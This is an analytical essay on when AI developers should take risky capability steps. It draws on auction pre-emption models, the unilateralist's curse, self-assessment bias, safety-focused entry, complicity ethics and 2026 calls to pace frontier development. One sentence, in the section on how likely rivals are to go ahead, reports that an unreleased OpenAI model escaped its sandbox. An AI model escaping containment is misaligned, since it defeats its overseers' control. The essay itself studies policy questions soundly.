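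The paper's main example is Ukraine's nuclear arsenal. After the Soviet Union broke up, 176 intercontinental missiles were left in Ukraine. Russia and the United States had no use for these old weapons but were very worried that other countries would get them. Ukraine agreed to join the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty as a non-nuclear state and began dismantling the missiles. In return, the United States pledged a first payment of $175 million. In 1994 it gave $350 million in economic aid, $350 million towards dismantling and $200 million more from President Clinton. Russia was thought to have cancelled about $900 million of debt, and Ukraine was asking for $3 billion in total to finish dismantling the missiles.

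The payments fit the theory, but they don't show that Ukraine was following it. Maintaining a working arsenal would have cost an estimated $5 billion or more a year, which was already a good reason to give it up. Jehiel and colleagues claim only to add an economic element to the explanation.

Kodritsch (2011), in *Mechanism Design in the Presence of Externalities*, emphasises that the seller's threats are so powerful because the seller can commit to them. Without that commitment, if buyer 1 refused to pay, the seller might prefer to bargain again instead of carrying out its threat. A buyer who expected that would have little reason to pay.

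Buyers could try to defeat the plan by agreeing that nobody will take part, which in the example would give both of them 0 instead of −9 and −7. But if buyer 2 stays out, buyer 1 can get the object for slightly less than the 1 it is worth, so buyer 1 has a reason to break the agreement, and so does buyer 2. Jehiel and colleagues find that this makes every such agreement unstable when the buyers cannot pay each other. If they can, some agreement usually leaves them better off than the seller's plan would, but the seller can also design a sale to break any agreement it expects.

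The results change somewhat when the seller doesn't know how much harm each buyer would do. A buyer's willingness to pay reflects what it would gain and what it fears from other buyers, but not the harm it would do to them, so a high bid is no evidence that the bidder would be careful, and the seller can allow only for the average harm. In an example with two buyers, Jehiel and colleagues draw each buyer's value, and the harm it would do to the other, independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The seller should raise its minimum price to 3/4, from the 1/2 that would be best without harms. A buyer who values the object at 0.8 can still win even if it would do harm of 1, and the group would then have been better off without a sale.

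### What carries over to AI

The logic of pre-emption carries over almost unchanged. Suppose two developers care only about the world, and developer j is sure that developer i will take a step unless j takes it first. In the auction notation, π_j is the value of the step to the world when j takes it, V_j, and α_ij is the harm when i takes it, −V_i. To get there first, j should be willing to accept a cost to the world of up to

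π_j + α_ij = V_j − V_i = A_j − A_i

The common value C cancels out when developer j compares taking the step with leaving it to developer i, so better estimates of C would not stop j from pre-empting i. If C = −3, A_j = +1 and A_i = −1, the step does 2 units of harm if j takes it and 4 if i does. Developer j should therefore be willing to give up as much as 2 units of value to pre-empt i, for example by cutting short some useful testing, even though it knows that the step is harmful.

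The two developers in this example also share an interest in nobody taking the step, since that is worth 0 and both alternatives are worse. As with the buyers who agree to stay out, this shared interest may not be enough to sustain an agreement. Each developer could still gain privately by breaking it, or take the step because it expects the other to.

AI differs in several ways, most obviously in that there is no seller. Ukraine had the missiles and could destroy them, but nobody owns a capability that doesn't exist yet, so nobody can credibly offer to keep it from everyone in return for payment. A developer paid to hold back could commit only itself, and a government could commit every developer under its laws but not those abroad.

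Pre-emption also achieves less when several developers can take the same step. Jehiel and colleagues assume that there is one object and at most one winner, so the winner permanently keeps the object from its rivals. A developer that moves first usually gains only a lead, such as the roughly four months between Claude Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3. If the rival will take the step soon anyway, moving first prevents only the harm the rival would have done in the meantime, plus any later harm that the first developer can arrange protection against during its lead. The figure A_j − A_i is therefore too high in most realistic cases, possibly far too high.

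The harms in the auction model are also fixed. Jehiel and colleagues assume that buyers can't make binding contracts about how the winner will behave after the sale. But a developer can change its conduct, and a regulator can sometimes force it to. Raising the less careful developer's A_i would reduce the reason for pre-emption without anyone needing to win a race.

The auction model is about harm to the bidders, while A_i and C are about value to the world. Two rival countries can each be right to fear the other getting a weapon, because each would suffer if the other did. But if two developers agree about what is good for the world, they cannot both be right that the other would do worse with the same step. If each hurries to take the step first because it believes this, at least one of them is wrong about how it or its rival would act.

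## How much a developer should defer to others who hold back

Suppose four of five frontier developers have decided against a capability step, and the fifth still thinks the step would do good. The argument that the fifth should defer to the others has four parts:

1. The other four could take the step.
2. They have held back because they judged it harmful.
3. Their judgment is evidence about what the step would be worth if the fifth developer took it.
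4. The fifth developer should therefore lower its own estimate, or hold back whatever it believes.

The second premise can easily be false. A company may skip a step because it lacks the computing power or because customers wouldn't pay for the result. In those cases, its restraint is not evidence that the step would be harmful.

The third premise depends on the step having the same value whoever takes it. If V_i = C + A_i, each of the four has judged the value of its own step, C + A_j. A company with weak security might decide not to train a model that is good at cyberattacks because thieves would soon steal the weights. That decision is little evidence about whether a company with strong security should train one. But if the company with weak security held back because it expected news of the capability alone to set off a race, its reason concerns C and applies to everyone.

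The fourth part combines deference in belief with deference in action. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025), about when to delegate decisions to AI systems, starts from the result that, under standard conditions, someone who would adopt an expert's beliefs would also let the expert decide. This stops being true when the person and the expert have different goals. Differences in carefulness have a similar effect even if the goals are identical, because a developer with A_i = +1 could fully accept its rivals' view that C = −0.5 and still be right to go ahead.

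### What a refusal reveals

Suppose C has mean 0 and variance 1, so a step by a typical developer is as likely to be good as bad. The developers' A_j values have mean 0 and standard deviation t. Developer j's estimate of its own step is C + A_j plus an error with variance 1, and all of these quantities are independent and normally distributed. Developer i hears the estimate but doesn't know how much of it comes from C. The estimate has variance 2 + t², of which C contributes 1, so if j's estimate is −1, i should lower its expectation of C by

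1/(2 + t²)

This is 0.44 if t = 0.5 and 0.17 if t = 2. A developer that rates its own A_i at 0.3 and has no other evidence should therefore refrain if t = 0.5, since its step is worth −0.14 on average, and proceed if t = 2, since its step is then worth +0.13 on average.

Several refusals together can still be a strong reason to hold back. If n developers each give an estimate of −1, C falls by n/(n + 1 + t²). With t = 2, three such estimates lower C by 0.38, so the developer with A_i = 0.3 should hold back after all.

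A developer often sees that a rival held back but doesn't learn the rival's estimate. The reduction is then about 0.80/√(2 + t²), which is 0.53 for t = 0.5 and 0.33 for t = 2. Differences in carefulness matter less here because, when carefulness varies a lot, a refusal tends to come from a developer with a very low estimate. The developer with A_i = 0.3 would be almost indifferent when t = 2.

Restraint by a careful developer is also much stronger evidence that C is low than restraint by a careless one. Suppose developer i knows that j is careful, with A_j = +1. If j still values its own step at −1, it must estimate C at −2, and i should lower its expectation of C by 1. If i instead knows that j is careless, with A_j = −1, the same valuation implies that j estimates C at zero, and i should not change its expectation.

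Developers could make their refusals more informative by explaining them. If developer j shared an estimate of C alone, with the same error, an estimate of −1 would lower developer i's expectation by 0.5, no matter how much carefulness varied.

These figures depend on the refusals being separate judgments, but developers may copy each other. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), a survey of how people learn by watching others, describes a case in which observing others takes no effort and gathering evidence takes a little. Everyone after the first person copies the first, so a long row of identical choices contains only one person's evidence. In the survey's basic model, people who follow the majority are better informed than dissenters. But if investigating takes effort and people can't observe others' choices perfectly, the dissenters are more accurate because they have investigated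 for themselves.

Economists disagree less than they seem to about whether observers eventually learn the truth when people also have private reasons for their choices. Smith and Sørensen (2000), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, show that learning can stall where "history offers no decisive lessons for anyone," which can happen if the mix of choices would look the same whether the truth was good or bad. Goeree, Palfrey and Rogers, in *Social learning with private and common values*, find that under weak conditions the choices always reveal the truth as the number of people grows, partly because people's private differences mean they don't all follow the herd. Both results are about long sequences of choices, but five to nine developers would produce only a short sequence.

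### Who acts first

If the developer with the highest estimate acts first, differences in carefulness also change who that is likely to be. When t = 0, the leader is simply the developer with the largest error. When t is larger, a developer may lead because it really would do better. Suppose each developer's estimate of V_i has an error with standard deviation s. Among five developers, the leader's expected error is

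1.16s²/√(s² + t²)

The estimates have a spread of √(s² + t²), and the highest of five is on average 1.16 times that spread above the mean. A fraction s²/(s² + t²) of the leader's margin over the mean is error, and the rest is a real advantage. The table uses s = 1, and its last two columns are for a step with C = −1, which would do harm if a typical developer took it.

| t | Leader's average error | Leader's average A_i | Chance that someone acts | Average value of the step if someone acts |
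|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.16 | 0 | 58% | −1.0 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.0 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 2.08 | 86% | +1.4 |

As the differences between developers grow, someone acts more often, but that developer is usually more careful and does less harm or even some good. A similar pattern appears in the optimizer's curse, in which the option with the highest estimate tends to turn out worse than expected. In simulations, Smith and Winkler (2007) found in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart.

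The leader still overestimates its step in every row, so it should discount its estimate somewhat, as bidders do. A bad enough step is still bad even when the better developers tend to take it. With C = −3 and t = 1, someone acts only about 8% of the time, but when someone does, the step is worth about −1.2 on average.

### The curse on self-assessment

The main objection is that developers have to estimate their own carefulness, and may do it badly. Suppose five developers agree about C, their true A_i values have a standard deviation of only 0.2, and each judges its own A_i with an error of standard deviation 1. The one that rates itself highest will on average think it is 1.19 better than a typical developer, when it is really 0.05 better. The curse still applies, but the developer that goes ahead is now the one with the highest opinion of itself rather than of the step. A developer that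 understood this would heavily discount its self-rating. If it rated itself at +1, it should expect its true A_i to be about 0.04.

Bias makes this worse because if every developer overrates itself by the same amount, more of them act, even though their order stays the same. With no real differences between developers, C = −1 and s = 1, adding 1 to each estimate raises the chance that at least one of five developers acts from 58% to 97%.

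The order can also change if careless developers overrate themselves more than careful ones do, but only if the difference in bias is larger than the real gap in A_i. Suppose a careful developer with A_i = +1 rates itself correctly. A careless rival with A_i = −1 that overrates itself by 1 has a self-rating of 0 and still comes second. If it overrates itself by 3, its self-rating is +2 and it goes first. If errors of that size were typical, the worst developers would tend to go first.

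Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, shows how a high opinion of oneself can speed up a race. In Tan's model, two developers compete for a prize V that only the first to deploy wins. Deployment costs I, and if the system turns out to be unsafe, both developers suffer a loss D. A developer that thinks its own system is safe with probability π_self, and its rival's with probability π_rival, sees an extra benefit in going first:

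D(π_self − π_rival)

Tan calls this the "saviour premium." Suppose I = 20 and D, the damage from a catastrophe, is 100. A developer that thinks it and its rival are each 80% likely to be safe will deploy if the prize exceeds 25. If it thinks its rival is only 70% likely to be safe, it will deploy if the prize exceeds 12.5. If D is also raised to 200, it will deploy for almost any prize, so greater concern about catastrophe makes it deploy sooner. The rival may reason the same way, believing that it is the safer developer.

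Tan calls this the unilateralist's curse, which seems too broad. If the developer is right that it is safer and that its rival would otherwise deploy, going first reduces the danger. But in Tan's model safety also improves with research time, so even a safer developer loses part of its advantage by hurrying.

Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who Tan says all justified moving faster by their belief that they were more competent at safety. Musk's comparison was with companies such as OpenAI and Google, while Altman's was with authoritarian alternatives, so their claims don't directly contradict each other.

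Bostrom and colleagues describe an older case, that of the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who noticed in 1939 that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible and at first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, Rotblat feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off the British atomic project. He later left the Manhattan Project, having concluded that he had misjudged both the rival and his own side, overestimating the German threat and underestimating the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively.

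### Evidence on self-assessment

People commonly rate themselves above average. Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues (2019), in *The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation*, combined the results of 124 published articles and found the effect large and robust.

People's tendency to overrate themselves seems to be especially strong for moral qualities. In *The Illusion of Moral Superiority*, Tappin and McKay (2016) asked 270 people recruited online to rate themselves and the average person on 30 traits, on a seven-point scale. On average, participants rated themselves 6.1 for trustworthiness and the average person 4.3. The gap was smaller for competence, at 5.9 against 4.5. Some of the gap could be reasonable, since people know less about strangers and may cautiously rate them near the middle of the scale. Tappin and McKay estimated how much this could explain and found that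 nearly everyone still inflated their own moral qualities, and by more than they inflated their ability or sociability. They also cite research in which violent criminals considered themselves more moral than law-abiding citizens.

People overrate themselves most on traits that are desirable but ambiguous. "Responsible" is probably such a trait for an AI developer, while "keeps its model weights on isolated servers" is much easier to check.

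The evidence that the worst performers overrate themselves most is weaker. *Primus inter pares effect in high schools* cites research on driving tests in Finland and the Netherlands, in which those who failed had largely overestimated their skill. But random error alone would produce some of this pattern, because a group selected for doing badly will include many people whose self-ratings were too high. People also don't always overrate themselves, and tend to think they are below average at unfamiliar tasks such as juggling, according to Hogarth and Karelaia in *Entrepreneurial Success and Failure*.

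Hogarth and Karelaia's main result is that too many people enter a market even if nobody is biased on average. In their model, entrepreneurs succeed only if their skill is above a threshold, but they see only a noisy signal of that skill. Some people who fall short will think they are good enough and enter, even if everyone is underconfident. Skilled people who underrate themselves stay out, and nobody sees the businesses they would have built. Similarly, a developer that would have been unusually careful may never join the frontier because it doubted itself.

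This also makes it harder to interpret surveys of people who have already entered. Hogarth and Karelaia cite one in which 81% of 2,994 entrepreneurs put their own chance of success at 70% or more, while only 39% said the same about businesses like theirs. Some of that confidence may come from selection, because people who rated their chances low would not have started a business. Frontier developers' confidence in their own safeguards may also come partly from selection, so it doesn't show that the whole field is biased, but it is still a poor guide to which developers are right.

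None of these studies tested AI companies. A company can use outside audits and compare its practices with its rivals', which should reduce the error, but it also has commercial reasons to believe it is careful.

### Institutions and other objections

Armstrong questions whether each actor needs to get this right. A market economy depends on people pursuing ideas that most others consider worthless, even though most of those ideas fail. The curse may be a good warning to an individual entrepreneur, but Armstrong thinks it is a poor argument against entrepreneurship. Actors need to be more careful when nobody else will catch their mistakes. Governments in the 1920s, for example, had little ability to detect or regulate pollution, so the designers of leaded petrol should have been far more cautious.

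Armstrong's reply also gives reasons, apart from safeguards, why some actors should be more cautious than others. A large technology company can give a product to a huge number of people at once, and if the product is popular, regulators may be unable to remove it. Armstrong therefore thinks a large company shouldn't rely on its own first judgment, while a small one whose product regulators could still withdraw has less to worry about. By the same reasoning, a developer should probably defer more when deciding whether to publish a model's weights than when deciding whether to offer a model it can later withdraw.

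Rare disasters are another of Armstrong's exceptions. There is little data about them, so people rely on models and reach very different conclusions. This means a larger s in the calculation of who acts first. If t stays at 1 and s rises from 1 to 2, the leader's average error rises from 0.82 to 2.08.

Some critics on online forums dispute the unilateralist's curse itself. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that it affects only actors who naively follow their own impressions. Suppose five people have impressions that are right 75% of the time. If one has a favourable impression and the other four have unfavourable ones, the chance that the step is good is only about 4%. Rational actors allow for this possibility by acting on a favourable impression only some of the time. As their number grows, the chance of a harmful step then levels off near 42% instead of approaching certainty.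 The essay also cites a study of federal auctions in which firms coped impressively well with the winner's curse. However, those firms were risking mainly their own money.

Other critics worry that deference would destroy the independent thinking that makes a group's judgment valuable. If nine out of ten people get their opinion from the same guru, their agreement amounts to a single opinion. These critics also point to people who did great good by acting alone, such as Harriet Tubman and Oskar Schindler. But Tubman and Schindler faced opponents with very different goals, while the unilateralist's curse is about people who all want the common good. One forum critic answers the first worry by suggesting that people form their own views but make important decisions together, which is similar to complying in action while disagreeing in thought.

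### Voting and fixed deciders

Developers who decide together have to be clear about what they are deciding. Suppose C = −0.5 and five developers have A_i values of +1, 0, 0, 0 and −1. If each correctly judges its own step and votes accordingly, they vote four to one against. That result is right for four of them but wrong for the careful developer, whose A_i is +1 and whose step would have been worth +0.5.

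The group could instead vote separately on whether each named developer should take the step. If all five estimated the same developer's V_i with independent errors of standard deviation 1, the error in their average would have a standard deviation of about 0.45. Averaging would also reduce the effect of the developer's high opinion of itself. But the voters would need to know a lot about one another's security and safeguards, and each would have a commercial reason to vote against its rivals.

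Bostrom and colleagues consider a wider vote, which might include everyone competent to judge the step or everyone it would affect. In their example, two of the three actors able to undertake an initiative favour it, but almost all of the millions of people it would affect think it is harmful. A wider electorate would also include people with no stake in believing that one developer is especially careful, though most would know little about that developer's practices.

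Rules that fix in advance who decides, such as letting only the tallest developer decide, can do harm when developers differ a lot. The next table shows the average value to the world of each opportunity to take a step with C = −1, counting zero if nobody takes it. There are five developers, and s = 1. A developer that is allowed to decide takes the step itself if its estimate is above zero. In the last column, the group knows which developer is the most careful.

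| t | Everyone acts on their own estimate | The tallest decides | The most careful decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.6 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| 2 | +1.2 | +0.3 | +1.3 |

When there are no differences, either rule prevents most of the harm. When t = 2, the tallest-decides rule loses most of the benefit, because the tallest developer is only as careful as the average developer. Letting everyone act does almost as well as choosing the most careful, but only because developers in the table are assumed to judge themselves without bias.

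Letting the most careful developer decide would require someone other than the developers to identify that developer. If the group relied on uninformative self-ratings, it would in effect choose at random. If the worst developers overrated themselves enough, it would do worse than random. Outside graders such as the Future of Life Institute already compare companies' safety practices, but their errors would have to be small relative to the real differences between developers. With t = 0.5 and a grading error of standard deviation 1, the highest-graded of five developers would on average be only about 0.26 better than a typical one.

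The grades would also have to fit the step, since a company could be excellent at filtering harmful requests and poor at guarding its weights. The most careful developer may not be the best judge of C, so the others should still share what they know about C before that developer decides. If it decides against the step, the others must hold back too, even if they disagree with the grades.

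## The argument that careful developers should work at the frontier

Nobody has the authority to pick the most careful developer and make the others wait. A developer that thinks it is unusually careful may therefore decide to take capability steps itself, before a less careful rival does. Joining or staying in frontier development for this reason is called safety-focused entry here. The case for it has six premises:

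1. If the careful developer holds back, someone else will take the step soon anyway.
2. Developers' practices differ in ways that matter to the outcome.
3. The careful developer will keep its practices once it is at the frontier.
4. The capability will stay with that developer and not pass to others through theft or copying.
5. Its entry will not speed up rivals by more than it gains.
6. It can tell that it is careful.

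If all six premises are true, the careful developer improves matters even by taking a harmful step, because the world would otherwise get a worse version of it. Evidence that people overrate their own moral qualities casts some doubt on the last premise.

### What the founders wrote

Sam Altman made a short version of the argument to Elon Musk on May 25, 2015, about half a year before they launched OpenAI, in the earliest message in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. He wrote that it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was "going to happen anyway," it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first." Altman proposed a Manhattan Project for AI whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. A month later he added that safety should be "a first-class requirement" and suggested a governing group of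 five, including himself, Musk and Bill Gates. By November the plan required the board's consent before OpenAI released anything that might compromise the safety of humanity.

OpenAI's founders seem to have worried about who would control AI at least as much as about safeguards. Musk feared that if Google's DeepMind won, its "one mind to rule the world philosophy" would prevail. The founders planned to spread the technology widely, which is hard to reconcile with the premise that the capability stays with the careful developer. In January 2016 a correspondent whose name is blacked out told Musk that publishing everything might increase the danger. His co-founder Ilya Sutskever replied that it would make sense to be less open as AI came closer, since someone unscrupulous with enough hardware could use the published work to build an unsafe system. He favoured sharing for the time being, partly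 because it helped with recruitment.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues for working at the frontier mainly because of the research it allows. The company expected some of the most serious safety problems to appear only in systems near human level, and some safety methods to work only on large models. It also thought that if large models turned out to be very dangerous, only experiments on large models could produce convincing evidence of the danger. Anthropic accepted that such research might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. It trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 but did not release it to the public until the gap between Claude and the best public models was smaller.

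This research argument applies whether or not a rival would otherwise take the step. If a developer learns from a model how to make later ones safer, and publishes what it learns, the benefit belongs in its A_i. But the benefit depends on other developers using the research. In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the company's statement, Matuschak finds it unpersuasive partly because it never explains why other labs would pay attention. Matuschak also points out that Anthropic's founders, funders and employees have strong incentives to accelerate, and asks why they would resist them.

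The current version of Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), argues in its introduction that if one developer paused to add protections while others went ahead without strong ones, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace." It says responsible developers would also lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic gives this as a reason for changing its earlier policy, but adds that the situation "has not yet arisen" and only seems likely enough to prepare for.

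The claim about the weakest protections is stronger than it needs to be. If the most careful developer paused, the pace would be set by the fastest remaining developer, whose protections might be average or even good.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explicitly compares the risk from AI with what it would be if Anthropic didn't exist. Amodei, the company's chief executive, argues that the chance of disaster depends on how developers build AI rather than being fixed, and says Anthropic's founders thought they could lower the total risk. He says the idea is to show that responsible practices are possible and let competition for staff and customers push rivals to copy them, not to rush to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He admits that this works better for the leading company and that being ahead "also accelerates the field." Anthropic's case now depends much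 more on changing what rivals do than the argument in Altman's email did, which was about getting there first.

### George and the weapons laboratory

Philosophers have long argued about people who do harmful work because someone worse would otherwise do it. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist who has poor health and small children and is struggling to find work. An older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. When George objects to such weapons, the colleague answers that the research will continue regardless and that, if George declines, the post will go to a chemist with no such scruples, who would probably pursue the research with more zeal.

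A utilitarian, who judges an act only by its results, has to say that George should obviously take the post. Williams thought many people would wonder whether that answer could be right. In his view, each person is specially responsible for their own actions. Telling George to set aside his deepest commitments because of another chemist's plans treats him as a mere channel for producing good results, which Williams called an attack on his integrity.

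William MacAskill takes a more favourable view of such choices in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014). If another applicant would have filled a harmful job, the person who takes it adds only the difference between what the two would do. Replacement is usually incomplete, though, because an extra willing applicant makes hiring slightly cheaper and so slightly increases the number of people doing the work.

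In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), Jonathan Glover examined cases in which each person's share of a harm seems too small to matter. In one, a hundred bandits each take one bean from each of a hundred villagers' bowls. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, but all the villagers go hungry. Similarly, every developer could truthfully say that AI would hardly slow down if it alone withdrew, even if AI would stop advancing if they all did.

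Writers on complicity doubt that making no difference is much of an excuse. Christopher Kutz argues in *Complicity* (2000) that people who knowingly join in a collective wrong share responsibility for it, even if it would have happened without them. His best-known example is the bombing of Dresden, where each bomber crew made almost no difference to the outcome. Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin are more permissive in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). They argue that contributing to a wrong always counts against an action, but that the action can still be right if it prevents enough harm. They discuss aid workers who fed refugees in camps controlled by the perpetrators of the Rwandan genocide.

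The sign of V_i determines how much this matters for a developer. If its own step does good overall, George's difficulty mostly disappears. If V_i = −2, the developer is harming some people to spare others more harm, and those it harms could reasonably complain about that choice. Someone who agrees with Williams could accept every number in the next calculation and still refuse to take the step.

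George's case is also easier in practice than a frontier developer's, because George helps by being slow and reluctant, whereas a developer has to be fast and very good at building AI just to stay at the frontier.

### The value of going first

Let q be the probability that a rival takes the step soon if developer i holds back. V_j is the value of the step when the rival takes it, and the acceleration cost K is the harm done if developer i's entry makes its rivals move faster. The counterfactual value of developer i's step is

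V_i − qV_j − K

Suppose V_i = −2, V_j = −10 and K = 3. If q = 0.9, the result is −2 + 9 − 3 = +4, so the developer should go ahead with a step it knows is harmful. If q = 0.4, the result is −2 + 4 − 3 = −1, and it should hold back. The two choices are equally good at q = 0.5.

Writing each value as C plus an actor-dependent part turns the formula into

(1 − q)C + A_i − qA_j − K

The numbers above fit C = −6, A_i = +4 and A_j = −4. When q = 1, the developer is sure that another will take the step, and the common value C drops out, as before. At q = 0.4, 60% of C still counts, which is 3.6 units of harm that the world might have avoided. A developer that is worried about its rivals but not sure they will take the step therefore can't ignore how dangerous the capability itself is.

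The result also depends on which rival would have acted. If that rival is a typical developer, with A_j = 0 and V_j = −6, the benefit of entry shrinks from 4 to 0.4 even at q = 0.9. The right comparison is with whoever would probably have gone next, but people who make the argument tend to compare themselves with the worst developer they can think of.

### Displacing a rival or only preceding it

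George keeps the other chemist out by taking the post, because only one person can have it, but a developer that goes first usually gains only a lead, and its rival can still take the same step later. The formula leaves out that later step because it counts the rival's step only when developer i holds back.

Suppose the rival is sure to follow some months later, and that by then people are better prepared, so its step does 7 units of harm instead of 10. If developer i enters, the world suffers 12 units of harm: 2 from developer i's step, 3 from acceleration and 7 from the rival's step. Without entry, the expected harm is 9 units, so the net benefit of entry falls from +4 to −3. Entry now reduces the expected harm from the rival by only 2 units, while developer i's step and the acceleration add 5.

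The next table varies both assumptions, with q = 0.9 and the other numbers as before.

| Chance that the rival follows | Later step worth −7 | Later step worth −4 | Later step worth −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +4 | +4 | +4 |
| 50% | +0.5 | +2 | +3.5 |
| 100% | −3 | 0 | +3 |

If the rival is certain to follow, entry helps only if the delay reduces the harm of the rival's step from 10 to less than 4. That could happen if developer i uses its lead well or if most of what the rival could do has already been done. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview based on this kind of reasoning, so the slow repairs that followed weaken the case for going first.

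A new developer can displace rivals to some extent by taking resources they need. A researcher who joins a careful company isn't working for a careless one, and the same goes for chips and customers. But a new developer can also increase the supply of those resources, for example by persuading investors that AI is a good bet. OpenAI's launch set off a bidding war for staff. On the day of the announcement, Altman wrote to Musk that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers," and OpenAI soon raised its founding team's salaries by $100,000.

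### How likely a rival is to go ahead

Altman's email started from the claim that nobody can stop humanity from ever developing AI. A developer weighing a particular step needs a narrower estimate of how likely a rival is to take that step within a given time. Suppose rivals need six months on average to reach the step and are equally likely to get there in any month if they haven't already. They will take it within a year about 86% of the time but within three months only about 39% of the time, so q is roughly 0.9 or 0.4 depending on the deadline. A sensible deadline is the point at which extra time would stop being useful for work such as finishing safeguards or fixing vulnerable software.

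The unilateralist's curse gives some support to a high q, because only one rival has to act. If four rivals decide independently and each is 40% likely to go ahead, the chance that at least one does is 87%. In practice their decisions are linked. A new law or an alarming accident could make several hold back together, which would make q much lower.

Recent experience suggests a high q over a year and a much lower one over a few weeks. Rivals needed about four months or less to come fairly close to Claude Mythos Preview. But developers sometimes pause. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI's own account of a pause in September,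 which the company said came "at a real competitive cost." Governments can also delay a step. According to Fortune (2026), US export controls made Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models unavailable for several weeks.

Anthropic has also shown that a leading developer can wait. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that the company delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said this was mainly to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, and not a response to a particular incident. The delay would have been a mistake if pausing just let careless developers take over, but it makes sense if waiting six weeks does little to weaken a leader's position and raises its A_i.

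How likely rivals are to act may also depend on what the leader does. *America First*, an essay on Substack, suggests that developers outside the United States may depend on the public capabilities of American models. If so, an American developer that held back would slow its followers too, and q would be lower than their present speed suggests. The essay describes this as speculation and calls for a measure of how much of each foreign release derives from American models, but no good measure seems to exist yet.

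Developers are also under some pressure to overestimate q. Musk told his colleagues in February 2016 that he had found it "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors." That is reasonable advice for a company that wants to win, but if a company follows it when deciding whether to take a harmful step, it will set q too high and the step will look better than it is. Joseph Rotblat made this kind of error when he overestimated the German threat.

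### Whether the prediction makes itself true

A developer that builds AI because it thinks AI is inevitable helps make it so. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) writes that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable," because technology develops where the money is, and regulation changes where that is.

For example, suppose two developers each want what is best for the world, and each believes that its own step is worth −2 and its rival's −10, with K = 3. Each will act if it puts the other's chance of acting above 0.5. If both put it at 0.9, both act, and each turns out to be right about the other. If both put it at 0.4, neither acts, and the world avoids the harm. The developers have the same values and technology in both cases, and only their expectations differ. A confident public statement that someone is bound to take the step could move them from 0.4 to 0.9.

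If the two developers agreed instead that the rival's step was worth −10 and developer i's step −2, a rival that cared only about the world would never act, because holding back would always be better than causing 10 units of harm. So the premise that someone will take the step anyway holds only if the rival is mistaken about the step, overrates its own care or wants something other than the common good.

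That suggests a reply to Karpf. If the rival acts for profit or national power, it will do so whatever careful developers say about inevitability, and this premise of the argument for entry holds. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that roughly 40% of the US stock market is tied to expectations about AI. A change of tone among a few safety-minded founders seems unlikely to outweigh incentives that large. Such founders probably had more influence in 2015, when the field was smaller and OpenAI's founders could recruit much of its best talent.

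Later events don't show who was right. Advanced AI did arrive after Altman predicted that nobody could stop it, but his company built much of it. Nobody can observe what Google would have done, or how fast, if OpenAI had never existed.

### A joint halt and the 2026 calls for pacing

The formula compares taking the step with holding back while everyone else carries on, so it leaves out the possibility of getting everyone to stop. Suppose a developer could stay out and campaign for a joint halt that would reduce the harm to zero. With the original numbers, and q = 0.9 if there is no halt, staying out would be better if the campaign had more than a 44% chance of success. That threshold rises to 57% if the developer could campaign just as well from inside the industry and would stop when the others did.

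A frontier developer has some advantages as a campaigner, since it can offer to stop and show what its models do. Anthropic said in 2023 that if safety proved practically unsolvable, its role would be to gather the evidence and sound the alarm so that the world could prevent the development of dangerous AI. That has worked less well than the company hoped. Anthropic (2026) concedes that its tests could no longer show clearly that biological risks were low, but could not show that they were high either, which left a weak case for action by others. A frontier developer also has a conflict of interest. Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow down, while preparing to sell shares to the public.

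In July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to pace automated AI development. Fortune describes the aim as verifying that a slowdown is happening and holding every company to the same rules at the same time. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for developers to improve their models more slowly. It proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that developers in democratic countries agree on standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that their governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators this access without waiting for others to do the same.

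Amodei distinguishes pacing from a halt, which he still considers infeasible and undesirable. He thinks the proposals for a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Today's models could, and an extra year or two spent studying them might greatly reduce the risk. This argument would support a temporary halt about as well as a slowdown. The claim that a halt is infeasible is harder to assess. Inspectors who can verify that a company is training slowly can presumably also verify that it isn't training at all, but a company or country would gain more by breaking a halt than by breaking a slowdown. A halt would also delay the medical and economic benefits that Amodei expects.

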